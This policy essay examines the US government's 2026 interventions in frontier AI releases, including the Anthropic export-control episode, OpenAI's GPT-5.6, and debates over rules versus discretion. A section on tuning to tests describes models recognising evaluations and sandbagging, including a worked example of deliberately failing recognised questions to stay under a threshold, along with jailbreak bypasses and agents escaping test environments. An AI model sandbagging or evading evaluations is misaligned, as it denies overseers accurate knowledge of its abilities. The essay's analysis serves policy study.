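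Trump also included a clause stating that nothing in the order's framework section may be read to authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause does not limit any powers that Congress has granted under other laws, and a later clause expressly preserves them. The order creates no rights that a developer could enforce in court.

The order gave the Commerce Department only a consulting role. Ten days after Trump signed it, the department used one of those other powers.

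### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but only Fable, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general release. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total trying to break those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic wrote at launch that it expected people to find narrower jailbreaks.

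It is unclear whether the government had agreed to the release. One source close to Anthropic told Reuters that the company had received the government's approval. Another told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government "did not object". Without explicit approval, a company has to guess whether the government accepts a launch. Nobody had yet designed a procedure that would have given a clear answer.

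On Thursday evening Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to an Anthropic source, at 1 p.m. on Friday they gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5.21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

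Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Lutnick had not formally ordered a shutdown, but the export control had the same effect as the recall officials had asked for earlier that day.

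The law firm Mayer Brown examined the legal basis in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" of diversion to military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

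Mayer Brown considered this use of the powers new in several ways. The department had apparently never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote access to cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend export controls to such access. Lutnick had also used a regulation about particular countries to restrict every foreign person, including citizens of close allies. One of Anthropic's customers sued, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

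The regulation set a standard, an "unacceptable" risk of diversion, and people can argue about whether a risk meets it, so Lutnick had weak discretion in Dworkin's terms. But the standard was written for goods and software that move from one owner to another, and it is little help in deciding how strong a chatbot's filters must be.

### The government's reasons and Anthropic's answer

Lutnick's official reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A Bloomberg report, which News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), found that he gave no basis for why the restrictions were necessary. Both descriptions can be true, because he named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but did not give Anthropic specific evidence of it.

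Officials told reporters more than Lutnick had told Anthropic in writing. A senior official quoted in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) blamed the company's "recklessness" for the controls, and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the government's first warnings. Another source told Axios that the controls would never have happened if Anthropic had acted to fix the problem or pause access. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to fix anything and said that the first call contained no details to act on.

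If the officials are right, Lutnick was responding to Anthropic's conduct as well as its model. Conduct is legitimate to consider, because a developer that is slow to deal with one jailbreak may be slow to deal with the next. It would also be difficult to write into a rule. But outsiders can hardly check a judgement about attitude, and here the two sides disagreed even about what Anthropic had said by phone.

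Anthropic responded that the technique added little risk beyond what other models already posed. In the demonstration it had seen, the technique uncovered a few minor software flaws that were already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Amazon had reported Fable finding. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable to write code that exploited one flaw, but every model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled models for bypasses this narrow, no frontier developer could release anything.

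Some independent experts agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. The researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position.

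This evidence is persuasive about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but less so about what someone else might have obtained by developing the same trick. Anthropic replies that it had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests as a safety margin, so a narrow bypass would usually unlock only those requests. That is a sensible design, but officials who heard about the bypass on Thursday night could not easily have confirmed by Friday afternoon that the margin would hold. According to Anthropic, government researchers later tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the alarm was probably excessive, although the government may not have known that on 12 June.

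Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions about his criteria in a *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by the office of Representative Sam Liccardo. They asked for the facts behind the finding about military intelligence, the technical evaluations, and the names of the bodies that had carried them out. They also asked whether the department had run the same tests on other companies' models, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026), but the government has not publicly explained the results.

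The nearest thing to a public criterion came from an unnamed official, who told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration, so the government could first make sure its own defences were strong enough. This is a reasonable purpose for a delay, and it implies when the delay should end. The Mythos bar is much less useful as a threshold, because a developer would need to know which of Mythos's abilities counted, how officials measured them, and whether they judged models with or without safeguards.

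### Partial return and withdrawal of the controls

On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again. He had concluded that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for some uses, and he allowed the company to provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of organisations, their foreign employees and its own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged.

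The model with fewer safeguards therefore came back first, even though the complaint had been that someone bypassed Fable's safeguards. This makes sense if officials trusted the listed organisations more than they trusted filters. But access then depended on being on the list, and Lutnick had published no criteria for inclusion.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing an evaluation of the diversion risks they "now presented", as Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Fable was available worldwide again the next day.

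It is unclear what changed his mind. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reported that he lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for its tests. Other developers would want to know whether the classifier or these promises were decisive, what classifier success rate is good enough, and whether they must make the same promises. Anthropic's blog post describes what one company did to satisfy the government once, which gives other developers some guidance but falls far short of a criterion.

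### GPT-5.6

While the controls on Anthropic were still in place, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch.

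OpenAI agreed. It began the limited release on 26 June, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). Employees also learned that there would be 20 partners. In its announcement, OpenAI called this a short-term step and wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including security defenders.

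The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July OpenAI announced that general release would follow on 9 July. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had given OpenAI permission. A White House official denied this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

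The White House was thus denying that it had approved the release or had the power to refuse it. This is probably right as a matter of law, since OpenAI was answering a request, but it leaves out that officials had chosen or approved the model's first customers. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" during its talks with the administration but did not say what they were, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S* (Smillie, 2026). Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the changes made GPT-5.6 safer, or whether the government would have accepted a release without them.

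Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, saw the government's request to OpenAI as an answer to whether Anthropic was a special case or the first example of a new policy. The request shows that Anthropic was not the only target. But the government made its request to OpenAI before launch, whereas it sent Anthropic a legal order, backed by criminal penalties, after launch. The difference could be due to timing, what Amazon had reported, how each company behaved, or the Pentagon dispute, all of which fit what is publicly known.

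### The August framework and the September accord

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. The benchmarks and thresholds are secret, as planned in Trump's order. The framework itself is not classified, but the White House did not publish it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026).

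The case for keeping the threshold secret is much stronger than the case for keeping the procedure secret. A published benchmark would be easier to game and might teach attackers something. Attackers seem unlikely to benefit from knowing which office receives a model, how long a review lasts, or whether a developer can see the results. A left-right coalition called on the White House to publish the framework (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*), but it remained unpublished on 13 October. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear by then which models the framework covered, who had seen it, and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

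Three people familiar with the policy told POLITICO that it would exempt open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). Because a capability threshold would already leave out weaker models, the exemption makes a difference only for open-weight models powerful enough to reach the threshold. A review before release would be most valuable for these models, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The exemption may have seemed harmless because open-weight models were less capable than the leading American ones.

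On 29 September, several companies signed a set of voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump also ordered federal agencies that day to use "Super Intelligence" as their term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

On 3 December, the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The auditors could start by checking whether each company follows its own policy, which would be worthwhile because those policies leave so much to the companies'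 judgement. The measures with deadlines cover how companies organise and check their safety work, but they do not define when a model is safe enough to release.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Critics call the result "de facto licensing" because developers need the government's permission in practice, though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, makes the fullest version of this argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). It argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one, because the administration decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public may have them.

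The steps differ a good deal in their legal force.

| Decision | What the government did | Legal force | Public criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider access to Mythos Preview, spring | Told Anthropic that it objected | None known | None |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Required a licence for all foreign nationals | Criminal and civil penalties | "Unacceptable risk" of diversion |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Exempted listed organisations | Licence still required for foreign nationals outside the exemption | "Appropriate safeguards" |
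| GPT-5.6, June and July | Asked for a limited release, then tested the model | None | None |
| August framework | Invited developers to submit models | None, officially | None, and the threshold is classified |

For 18 days, Anthropic's two models were under an actual licensing requirement, at least for foreign nationals, so "de facto licensing" is too weak a term for their case. Whether the term fits the other cases depends on whether companies felt free to refuse.

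A government request can work like an order if developers fear what might follow a refusal. One person familiar with the Anthropic case predicted to Axios, "Companies will not screw with the White House." In an invented example, a two-week limited release would cost a developer $100 million and a forced shutdown would cost it $1 billion. The developer should refuse the request only if it thinks the chance that refusal leads to a shutdown is below 10%. Before 12 June it might have put that chance at 1%, so refusing would have cost it $10 million on average. If the Anthropic episode raises its estimate to 20%, refusing costs $200 million on average. The developer then agrees, even though the law on voluntary requests has not changed and no official has had to threaten anyone.

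The June order's no-licensing clause restricts only what officials may do under one section of that order, and Lutnick imposed the export controls under a different law. The Center for American Progress therefore overstates one part of its case when it calls the controls a "stark contradiction" of the order. The controls contradicted what developers had reasonably understood from the order, that they could decline to take part without being punished.

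The arrangement also differs from licensing. A developer that does not want to work with the government can still release a model without applying to anyone, and open-weight developers are reportedly outside the framework. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, noted that the order sets no penalties for staying out, although companies that do so may be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or being chosen as trusted partners. In other ways, the American arrangement is worse for developers than an ordinary licence. Licence applicants can usually read the requirements, expect an answer by some date and appeal against a refusal. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI had to satisfy the government without published requirements, a deadline for its answer or a way to appeal.

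"De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes how the government treated the most capable closed models in June and July. It is less certain that the term fits the period after August, because the White House has not published the framework that would settle the question.

### The case for acting quickly and secretly

The administration argues that a new kind of danger called for quick action. Trump's order described advanced AI as creating "new national security considerations" that agencies had to deal with together. Officials said they imposed the controls on Anthropic as a last resort, after spending a morning trying and failing to persuade the company, and that it could have avoided them.

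People outside the administration mostly supported the government's power to intervene and were more critical of how it had used it. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Mythos "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done something similar. Mayer Brown found that the concern about foreign military intelligence had a factual basis, given the models' reported hacking abilities. Anthropic wrote on the day of the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. Two days earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounted. The same essay quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who called the directive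 "baffling" because the administration was loosening controls on chip sales to China while cutting off allies that used Mythos to find flaws in their own systems.

The need for speed is the best argument for the decision of 12 June. If a jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full abilities, attackers could have used it within hours, and no published procedure existed to stop them. Suspending a hosted model is also fairly easy to reverse. Users lost about 19 days of access, including security defenders who could have used the models to fix flaws, while a serious attack could have done permanent damage. But the need for speed weakens as the days pass, so it can justify a suspension on the first evening much more easily than the lack of stated conditions for lifting it two weeks later. It hardly applies to GPT-5.6, where officials intervened before any launch and had time to negotiate.

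There are also good reasons to keep a working jailbreak secret from the public, but they do not justify withholding the details from the developer. Anthropic said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence and that it had to work out which report had prompted the directive. If that account is right, secrecy delayed the fix the government wanted, because a developer cannot fix a flaw without knowing what it is.

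The argument for deciding case by case is stronger in principle. Kaplow's reasoning favours standards over detailed rules when cases are rare and unlike each other, and in June nobody had experience of regulating a model like Mythos. A precise threshold written in May might well have been a bad one. But Davis's advice to start with individual cases depended on publishing the reasons for each decision. The administration dealt with three such cases between April and July and did not publish an adequate explanation for any of them. Developers and Congress could therefore learn very little from these cases about when to stop a release, although officials may have learned a good deal.

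## Predictability

Predictability is a developer's ability to forecast the outcome and date of a release decision before it builds the model, which can take a year and hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic and OpenAI could forecast neither when they dealt with the US government in June 2026. Published rules would help, but they make some parts of a decision much easier to forecast than others, and a developer that knows exactly where a limit lies can also look for ways around it.

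### Criteria, timing and consequences

A developer can predict the criteria if it knows what the decision-maker will test and which results are good enough. It can predict the timing if it knows when the decision will come, and the consequences if it knows what will happen to a model that fails or to a company that declines the review.

The timing of a regulator's decision can be much easier to predict than the outcome. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to act on 90% of new drug applications within six months of accepting them for priority drugs, and within ten months for others. Among new drugs filed in the 2024 fiscal year, it met the target for 95% of priority reviews and 93% of standard ones, according to the FDA's *Performance Report to Congress*. But it approved only 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones in the first round of review.

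The June controls on Anthropic were unpredictable in all three ways, and the consequences were probably the hardest to foresee. Anthropic could have guessed that officials would ask about jailbreaks, but it had little reason to expect a licence requirement.

Predictable decisions can still be bad ones. A government that banned every new model would be perfectly predictable.

### From published tests to safer releases

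Supporters of rules argue that published tests let developers forecast a release decision. They expect developers with a good forecast to invest in safeguards earlier, which they say makes releases safer.

Developers can use a published test to predict release decisions only while the test stays the same. In 2023 the US government required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists that requirement as revoked. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold as technology changes, and companies often rewrite their own policies. Lawmakers could promise to judge each model by the test in force when its training began. That would help developers plan, but regulators could not then apply an improved test to models whose training had already begun.

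The developer also has to forecast whether its model will meet the threshold. This is easy for a compute threshold, because the developer chooses how much compute to use in training, but much harder for a capability threshold. OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical" itself, yet did not conclude that Astra might meet it until less than a month before the release.

Even a rough forecast can justify early investment. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and takes six months to build. A developer that starts during training has it ready for launch, while one that waits for an official to demand it pays the same $50 million and loses another $300 million in delayed sales. If *q* is the chance that the official will demand it, building early is worthwhile when 50 < 350*q*, or *q* is above about 14%. A published requirement puts *q* near 100%, so the developer builds the safeguard early.

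An unpredictable official does not always discourage investment, since a developer that sees a 30% chance that the official will demand a safeguard still builds it early. Uncertainty about which safeguards the official will demand is a bigger problem. If there are five possible safeguards, and each has an independent 10% chance of being demanded, the developer builds none of them early, even though there is a 41% chance that it will need at least one. Published criteria would help most in this case, because the developer would know which safeguards to spend money on.

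Anthropic's level 3 safeguards are decent evidence that early investment works, since the company described them in 2023 and had them ready when it needed them in 2025. But after the June controls, it trained its new classifier in less than three weeks, with no published requirement to guide it. With more time, it might have avoided blocking so many harmless requests. A list of required safeguards can also misdirect early investment, because it gives developers less reason to work on dangers that nobody has listed.

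### Training just under a compute limit

A developer that stops just short of a threshold is doing what lawmakers wanted if the threshold is in the right place. It is gaming the threshold if it lowers the number that regulators measure but leaves the danger unchanged.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates how much training compute a developer could save with several techniques while keeping similar capabilities.

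| Technique | What the developer does | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model reuse | Trains a new model with the help of an existing one | Up to about 10 times less training compute |
| Model expansion | Enlarges a trained model instead of starting again | 20% to 76% less training compute |
| Extra computation during use | Lets the model work for longer on each request | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more computation per request |

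Pistillo and Villalobos caution that these estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. They also recommend counting fine-tuning compute towards the threshold once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

Extra computation during use, which looks like the largest loophole, is expensive at scale. If a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ operations instead of 10²⁶, and makes up the difference by using 10¹⁸ operations per answer instead of 10¹⁵, it saves 9.9 × 10²⁵ operations in training. The extra computation per answer would cancel that saving after about 100 million answers, which a popular chatbot could give within days. The method is much better suited to a few valuable tasks, such as finding a way into a bank's network, which are the uses that most worry regulators.

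Regulators could count this computation too, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that the threshold would then depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself. Developers can't calculate that usage before launch, so closing the loophole would make the compute threshold much less predictable. Even training compute is harder to verify than it sounds. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), companies do not always track the exact amount and could claim to have spread it across several models.

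The incentive to train just under a limit also depends on how far above it the developer planned to go. Suppose the legal duties cost $10 million. A developer that planned to use 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations can avoid the European threshold by cutting its training by about a tenth, which might cost it $2 million in sales. A developer that planned to use 10²⁶ would have to cut its training by nine-tenths, and would rather pay the $10 million. Trimming is therefore mostly a problem among models near the threshold, and it does make them slightly weaker. The techniques in the table are more worrying because they can let a much more capable model avoid the legal duties.

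### Tuning to a test, and models that recognise one

Companies normally want high scores on benchmarks, but a developer has an incentive to score low on a published test of dangerous capabilities, because a low score means fewer duties. It could train its model to refuse or fail the published questions while leaving it able to answer similar ones. On a test of safeguards, the developer wants a high score, and could train the model to refuse the published attack prompts without making it much better at refusing new ones.

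A model may also distort the result without its developer's help by sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than it can. To sandbag only in tests, a model has to distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could do this on 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than its predecessors.

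Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognize a test when asked directly. Without being asked, a model might never consider whether it is in a test, or might consider it and behave the same anyway. But some models do mention the possibility unprompted. During the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the share of cases in which it mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80%.

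*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models underperformed more when researchers wrote prompts to strengthen their suspicion of being tested. The exception was coding, where models stated in their reasoning that they intended to do badly but still wrote code that worked. This is mildly reassuring about tests of hacking, but less so about question-and-answer tests in biology. The reassurance also may not last, since OpenAI found that Astra, when testers pushed it, could do badly on a test without its monitors noticing.

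A model could score below a threshold by recognising only some of the test questions and deliberately getting those wrong. Suppose it could answer 60% of a virology test correctly and the threshold is 31%. If it recognises a share *r* of the questions and gets all of those wrong, it scores 0.6 × (1 − *r*), which is below 31% once *r* passes about 48%. Questions in the same test tend to look alike, so a model that recognises one will probably recognise most of them. An honest developer could then publish a reassuring score without knowing that it understates the model's ability.

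### Whether to keep tests secret

Keeping test questions secret works best against developers that tune their models to a test, since they cannot train on questions they have not seen. It does not address extra computation during use, and it only partly helps with models that recognise tests. Some of that recognition may come from public benchmarks in the training data, and secrecy would prevent that. But a model can also recognise a test, even a classified one, from artificial wording or an unusually tidy task. Making tests more like real use would address those cues better than secrecy.

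Keeping the test questions secret also does not require keeping everything else secret. In *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, Londoño (2026), a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that the government should hide details that would help attackers. He sees no such reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. This seems right, since students can prepare for an exam when their school publishes the syllabus and pass mark but keeps the questions secret.

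Keeping a test's questions hidden while publishing its threshold can make developers more careful. A developer would write its own practice test, which would predict the real score imperfectly. If the prediction has a standard error of five percentage points and the threshold is 31%, a developer that wants a 95% chance of staying under it has to aim for about 23%, compared with 30% if the questions were public.

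Keeping the questions hidden prevents outsiders from checking whether they are good. A regulator could publish old questions once it had replaced them, as exam boards do, but experts would have to keep writing new ones, and some questions about weapons would have to stay secret permanently. The August framework in the United States keeps much more than the questions secret.

### How discretion becomes predictable

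Even without a fixed test, officials can make their decisions easier to forecast by following precedent. If an agency publishes its reasons and treats similar cases alike, a developer can compare its model with earlier ones. But few companies release frontier models, so precedents build up slowly, and they may go out of date quickly. A decision in 2026 that a filter was good enough may be little help in judging a 2028 model that can get round filters.

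Regulators can give guidance without relying on earlier cases. The FDA aims to answer most meeting requests from companies within 14 or 21 days and to send minutes within 30 days of a meeting. In a special protocol assessment, it also reviews the design of a planned trial, usually within 45 days, before the company pays for the trial. Halfway through training, an AI regulator could similarly give a developer a written view on its planned tests and safeguards. The final decision would still involve judgement, but the developer would know earlier what the regulator was likely to object to.

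Deadlines limit an agency's "time discretion", its freedom to choose when to decide (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*). An agency with unlimited time can block a product without refusing it. A deadline is reliable only if the agency faces consequences for missing it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay*, which concerns rulemaking, explains that Congress can set non-binding time frames, firm deadlines, or deadlines with penalties. If Congress has left a decision to an agency's discretion, courts will dismiss a lawsuit over the delay.

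The FDA's review target and the 30-day limit in the June 2026 executive order both help developers plan, but they have different effects when reviewers run late. If the FDA misses its target, the company has to keep waiting, and a safe drug reaches the market late. Under the order, a developer can move on to trusted partners after 30 days whether or not officials have finished, which may let a dangerous model through.

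### What review clocks did to drug safety

Congress introduced time targets for the FDA's drug reviews in 1992. Drug companies agreed to pay fees, and the agency agreed to the targets. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Critics worried that deadlines would make reviewers rush. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals piled up just before the deadlines. Once priority drugs had a six-month target, the rate at which the FDA approved drugs still under review was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and it fell sharply by the eighth. There had been no such peak before 1992. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of other drugs of later receiving a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, and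 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this in *Time Enough for Safety*. They reported clear errors in the data and obvious factors that the analysis had left out. After they corrected for both, the relationship was neither robust nor statistically significant. Withdrawals are rare, so a few misclassified drugs could greatly change a ratio like 6.92.

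Later research gives the effect some support, although it looks smaller. HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* summarises a study of drugs approved between 2001 and 2010, which found safety problems 1.9 times as often in drugs approved near a deadline. The study also found fewer problems in drugs that the FDA had reviewed in under 200 days. This suggests that speed alone is not the danger, although a quick review may simply mean that the evidence was clear.

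Removing formal deadlines does not guarantee unhurried decisions. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more adverse effects. Long reviews do not guarantee safety either. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, found that among drugs approved after October 2013, those reviewed for more than 400 days tended to face safety action sooner, perhaps because difficult drugs take longer to review.

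None of these studies assigned deadlines at random, so they cannot show how many of the problems the deadlines caused. Rushing at the end of a review probably does some harm. But earlier approval also saves lives, and Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of the deadlines may outweigh the harm.

An AI regulator with a review deadline would need enough staff to meet it. Fees pay for more than half of the FDA's drug-review budget. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the US government, has a budget of $15 million. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes that as too small for reliable and systematic assessment. A strict deadline would be a bad idea for such an underfunded agency, since it would have to choose between missing the deadline and approving models it had barely examined.

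### Cato's comparison with drug approval

Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, argued in July that the United States had ended up with something worse than the "FDA for AI" that opponents of AI regulation often warn against. He thinks drug-style approval is deeply flawed and unsuited to AI, but the FDA has to decide on technical grounds tied to specific risks, under powers that Congress has defined, and companies can see its reasons and challenge them. After the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases, nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The government had also given no warning that it might use export controls as a penalty.

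The argument that rules are more predictable than discretion is strongest for the consequences of a decision. A drug company whose application fails can usually find out why and apply again, while Anthropic had to negotiate its way out of a restriction it had not expected. The argument is weaker for the criteria, since nearly a third of standard drug applications fail in the first round, even after decades of guidance.

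Londoño's comparison also works best with the FDA as it was before June 2025, when the agency began a programme that gives selected drugs a review of one to two months. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *Hazards Ahead for FDA's Drug Review Process* (2026), the former FDA official Grail Sipes called the selection process opaque and its priorities poorly defined. Commissioner Marty Makary has estimated that a place in the programme is worth more than $100 million, so a choice that companies cannot forecast matters a great deal to them. Al-Faruque reported in *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* (2026) that industry groups had asked the agency for more transparency. An established agency can therefore become less predictable quite quickly if its leaders take on new discretion.

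Drug reviewers also have better evidence, because they can look at trials in which patients either recovered or did not. Bailey (2026), in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance*, agrees that American policy has lacked a clear standard and a predictable process, but adds that the country has no reliable way to measure frontier AI risk. An AI agency could copy the FDA's procedures within a few years and still be unable to forecast harm nearly as well as the FDA does.

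Defenders of case-by-case review can reply that a fixed test may miss a new danger. In the weeks before 24 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed serious failures to contain AI agents, according to LawAI (2026). A test written that spring to measure whether a model helps human hackers would not have covered an agent that broke out of its test environment. Officials who had promised to release every model that passed would have had to break that promise or ignore the new danger.

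Drug approval is predictable for companies even though it does not rely on a fixed test. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, and the FDA has filled in most of the details of that standard itself. Reviewers can respond to a side effect that nobody predicted, and the company still knows who will decide, roughly when, and what it can do about a refusal. An emergency power over AI models could be predictable in much the same way. Nobody can forecast when a new danger will appear, which is a good objection to a fixed test, but Congress could settle in advance who may suspend a model, what evidence the developer must receive, and how long the suspension can last without a new decision.

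## Fairness

A predictable release decision can still be unfair, for example if an official is known to always approve one company's models. People who call a decision unfair usually mean that the decision-maker treated similar developers differently, skipped part of a fair procedure (notice, reasons, a hearing or an appeal), or put too much of the burden on those least able to bear it. A decision can be fair in one of these senses and unfair in another. A regulator that sends every developer the same 500-page questionnaire, with a right of appeal, treats them alike and follows a fair procedure, but a company with ten employees will spend a far larger share of its working time on the answers than a large one.

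### Fuller's requirements of law

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller described a king named Rex who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides cases without general rules, keeps his rules secret, applies them retroactively, writes them unintelligibly, lets them contradict each other, demands the impossible, changes them constantly, and ignores them when he judges cases. Fuller drew a requirement from each failure, and thought that a system that completely failed any one of them was not law.

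Two of Fuller's requirements, that officials have general rules and follow them, support treating like cases alike. The first gives less support than it seems to, because Fuller asked only for rules of some kind and considered a ban on laws that single out particular people to be a separate principle of fairness. The second gives more, because officials who apply a published threshold to one developer and quietly waive it for another are not following their own rule. Fuller also saw much of fair procedure, including the rights to have a lawyer, question hostile witnesses and appeal, as a way to keep officials to the rules they had announced.

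Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's June 2026 letter to Anthropic falls well short of these requirements. It applied to a single company and required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, whom it had no reliable way to identify. Some of this is excusable, since an emergency order has to name somebody and nobody can publish a rule for a danger they have not foreseen. The letter also gave no explanation, which is harder to excuse because Lutnick could have included one.

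### One threshold for every developer

A single published threshold protects well against favouritism. If the limit is 60% on a hacking test, an official cannot release a friend's model that scored 65% and hold back a critic's that scored 61% without everyone noticing.

But cases that a threshold treats alike may be alike only in what it measures. Suppose two developers each train a general-purpose model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations. One removes most material about hacking from the training data, and the other spends months training its model on hacking exercises. Both models exceed the European Union's compute threshold, so both developers start with the same duties, although the second model is far more dangerous.

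European lawmakers foresaw that a single threshold could treat some developers unfairly. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk. Its developer can try to rebut that presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities are comparable. Both corrections make the treatment fit the danger better, but they bring back the judgement that a single number was supposed to remove. One developer may also win an exemption that an equally deserving one never requests.

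### Who pays for compliance

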